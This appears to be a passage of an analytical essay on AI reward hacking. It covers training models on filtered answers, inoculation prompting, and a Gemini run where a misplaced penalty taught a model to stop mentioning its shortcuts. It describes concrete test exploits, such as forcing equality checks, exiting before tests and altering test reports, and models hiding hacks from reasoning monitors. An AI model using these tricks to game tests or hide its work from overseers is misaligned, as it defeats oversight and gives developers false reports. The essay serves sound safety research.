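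On new problems of the same kind, the retrained model hacked significantly more than it had before training. When the researchers trained on honest answers but left the system prompt in place, the model hacked less than before.

The likely reason is the reasoning that the model writes before each program. In the training examples, half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent pointed out that a test was wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, the model wrote that it could build a workaround for the incorrect tests, then wrote a correct program. Because the encouragement had been removed from the prompt, these examples taught the model to think about passing wrong tests even when the prompt didn't suggest it.

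If the design specification is the rule that programs must not special-case, the failure lies between the training signal and what the model learned. The label "design-revealed gap" is then correct, but it would not have led anyone to examine the reasoning. The training signal was arguably wrong too. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce the reasoning along with the program, but the researchers had filtered the examples by their programs alone. On this view, the labels were perfect for only part of what the model learned from.

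The case also differs from CoinRun in that it involves no distribution shift, since Azarbal and colleagues drew their training and test problems from the same set. By contrast, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital took an X-ray rather than to recognize the disease. An X-ray from an unfamiliar hospital could expose that error.

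One rival explanation is that a model's text can carry its habits in subtle patterns unrelated to the text's meaning. Such patterns should mainly affect the model that wrote the text, so Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hacked less. But every model hacked more than it did after training with the system prompt left in, so these patterns can't be the whole explanation. They may still have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where it was strongest.

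Training on the programs without the reasoning would be a more direct test. A commenter who proposed it expected most of the effect to vanish, and Azarbal agreed that the test would be valuable. Turner concludes more broadly that training reinforces the computations that led to a rewarded output. Another commenter replied that this goes beyond the result, because training makes the written reasoning more likely through whatever internal computation is easiest, which may not be the one that originally produced it.

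Azarbal and colleagues think their procedure is almost certainly not why current frontier models exploit tests. But it shows that filtering out every bad answer doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid giving them.

### Changing the prompt and leaving the reward alone

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025) used a plainly flawed reward. Its coding environments accepted three exploits, which *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* later copied. A model could make every comparison come out as "equal", end the program before the tests ran, or alter the test report to show a pass. Models that learned such exploits also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers changed the training prompt to present the exploits as acceptable but kept the same reward, the models learned something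 different and misbehaved less in other ways.

The first failure was a mismatch between the training signal and the designers' intentions, because the tests rewarded exploits that the designers did not want. An exploit earns as much training reward as an honest solution, so there is no design-revealed gap relative to that reward. The second failure, the wider misbehaviour, is one of generalization from the training signal to the learned objective. A developer who looked only for a design-revealed gap would find the wider misbehaviour but could overlook the faulty tests that led to it. Repairing the tests would presumably have prevented both problems, while the new prompt reduced the wider misbehaviour even though the tests still rewarded exploits.

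*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* gives some idea of how far reward hacking can spread, using experiments on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. After fine-tuning on exploits that did minor harm, the rate of successful exploits in tasks where they did serious harm rose from 28 to 78 percent. Fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of exploits that required evading oversight from 23 to 50 percent. But all the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the models may partly have learned how to respond to that kind of task.

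Changing the training prompt in this way is called inoculation prompting. As *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes it, developers take training examples that may contain an unwanted trait and add prompts that elicit it, then remove those prompts when people use the model. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), this works because the prompt brings the model's behaviour closer to what the examples show, leaving less for training to change.

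A simplified calculation illustrates this. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the one in the training example a probability of $p$. A standard training step raises that answer's score in proportion to

$$1-p$$

Without an inoculation prompt, the model might give a malicious answer a probability of 0.05. Training on that answer then pushes the model toward it with a strength of one minus the probability, or 0.95. If the prompt asks for malice, the probability might be 0.9 and the push only 0.1, so the same example changes the model about a tenth as much. Azarbal and colleagues did the reverse by removing a prompt that had made talk of passing wrong tests likely, so training had to push harder to make the model reproduce that talk.

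The calculation can't explain everything. In *Inoculation Prompting*, only prompts whose meaning fitted the trait were effective, as one would expect if the prompt has to make the trait more likely. But inoculating a model against writing in Spanish also affected how much it learned to write in capitals, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

Those experiments used only supervised fine-tuning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested inoculation prompts in reinforcement learning and compared them with inoculating the model earlier in training. When the models trained on two tasks together, the prompts worked better than the earlier inoculation. When the researchers appended a set of instructions to every test prompt, misalignment rose most in models with no inoculation, less but still appreciably in those inoculated earlier, and barely in those trained with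 inoculation prompts.

However, inoculation may teach a model when to misbehave without removing the tendency. The model would behave well under ordinary prompts but still exploit tests under a prompt similar to the one used in training. An auditor who never tried such a prompt would see no gap, as happened with the model that flattered only Anthropic's employees.

Two models can therefore train on the same problems with the same reward function and learn different things because of a sentence in the prompt. If the design specification is just the reward function, both models have the same specification, so it can't explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues use the term more broadly to include the training environment, which makes the prompt part of the specification. Inoculation is then a way of correcting the specification, even though the reward function still rewards exploits.

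### A penalty in the wrong place

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a case where the training code applied a different objective from the one the developers intended. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning too, so the model could reduce the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

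Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives results from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, features of the solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26 percent more common, while words related to hacking became 61 percent less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

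If the 26 percent increase roughly tracks the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 by the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled, while mentioned hacks would have fallen by only a tenth, from 89 to 80. Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

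In the five-level version of the 2018 scheme, this is a gap between the design and implementation specifications. The three-level scheme has only the label "design-revealed gap" for it, which is accurate but would also fit a model that had learned to hide its shortcuts under a penalty that worked as intended. Scoring the behaviour helps only if one knows which penalty to use, because mentioning a shortcut in the reasoning does not affect the score under the intended penalty but lowers it under the one that actually ran. Finding the cause requires checking what the code was grading.

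Google also had a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the misplaced penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase in hacking, since a model can learn more exploits from any imperfect grader.

What the model learned is also unclear. It may have kept planning its shortcuts but concealed them by leaving out the incriminating words. Or it may have learned to take shortcuts by habit, with no plan to write down. Either would produce fewer suspicious words and a larger share of unmentioned hacks.
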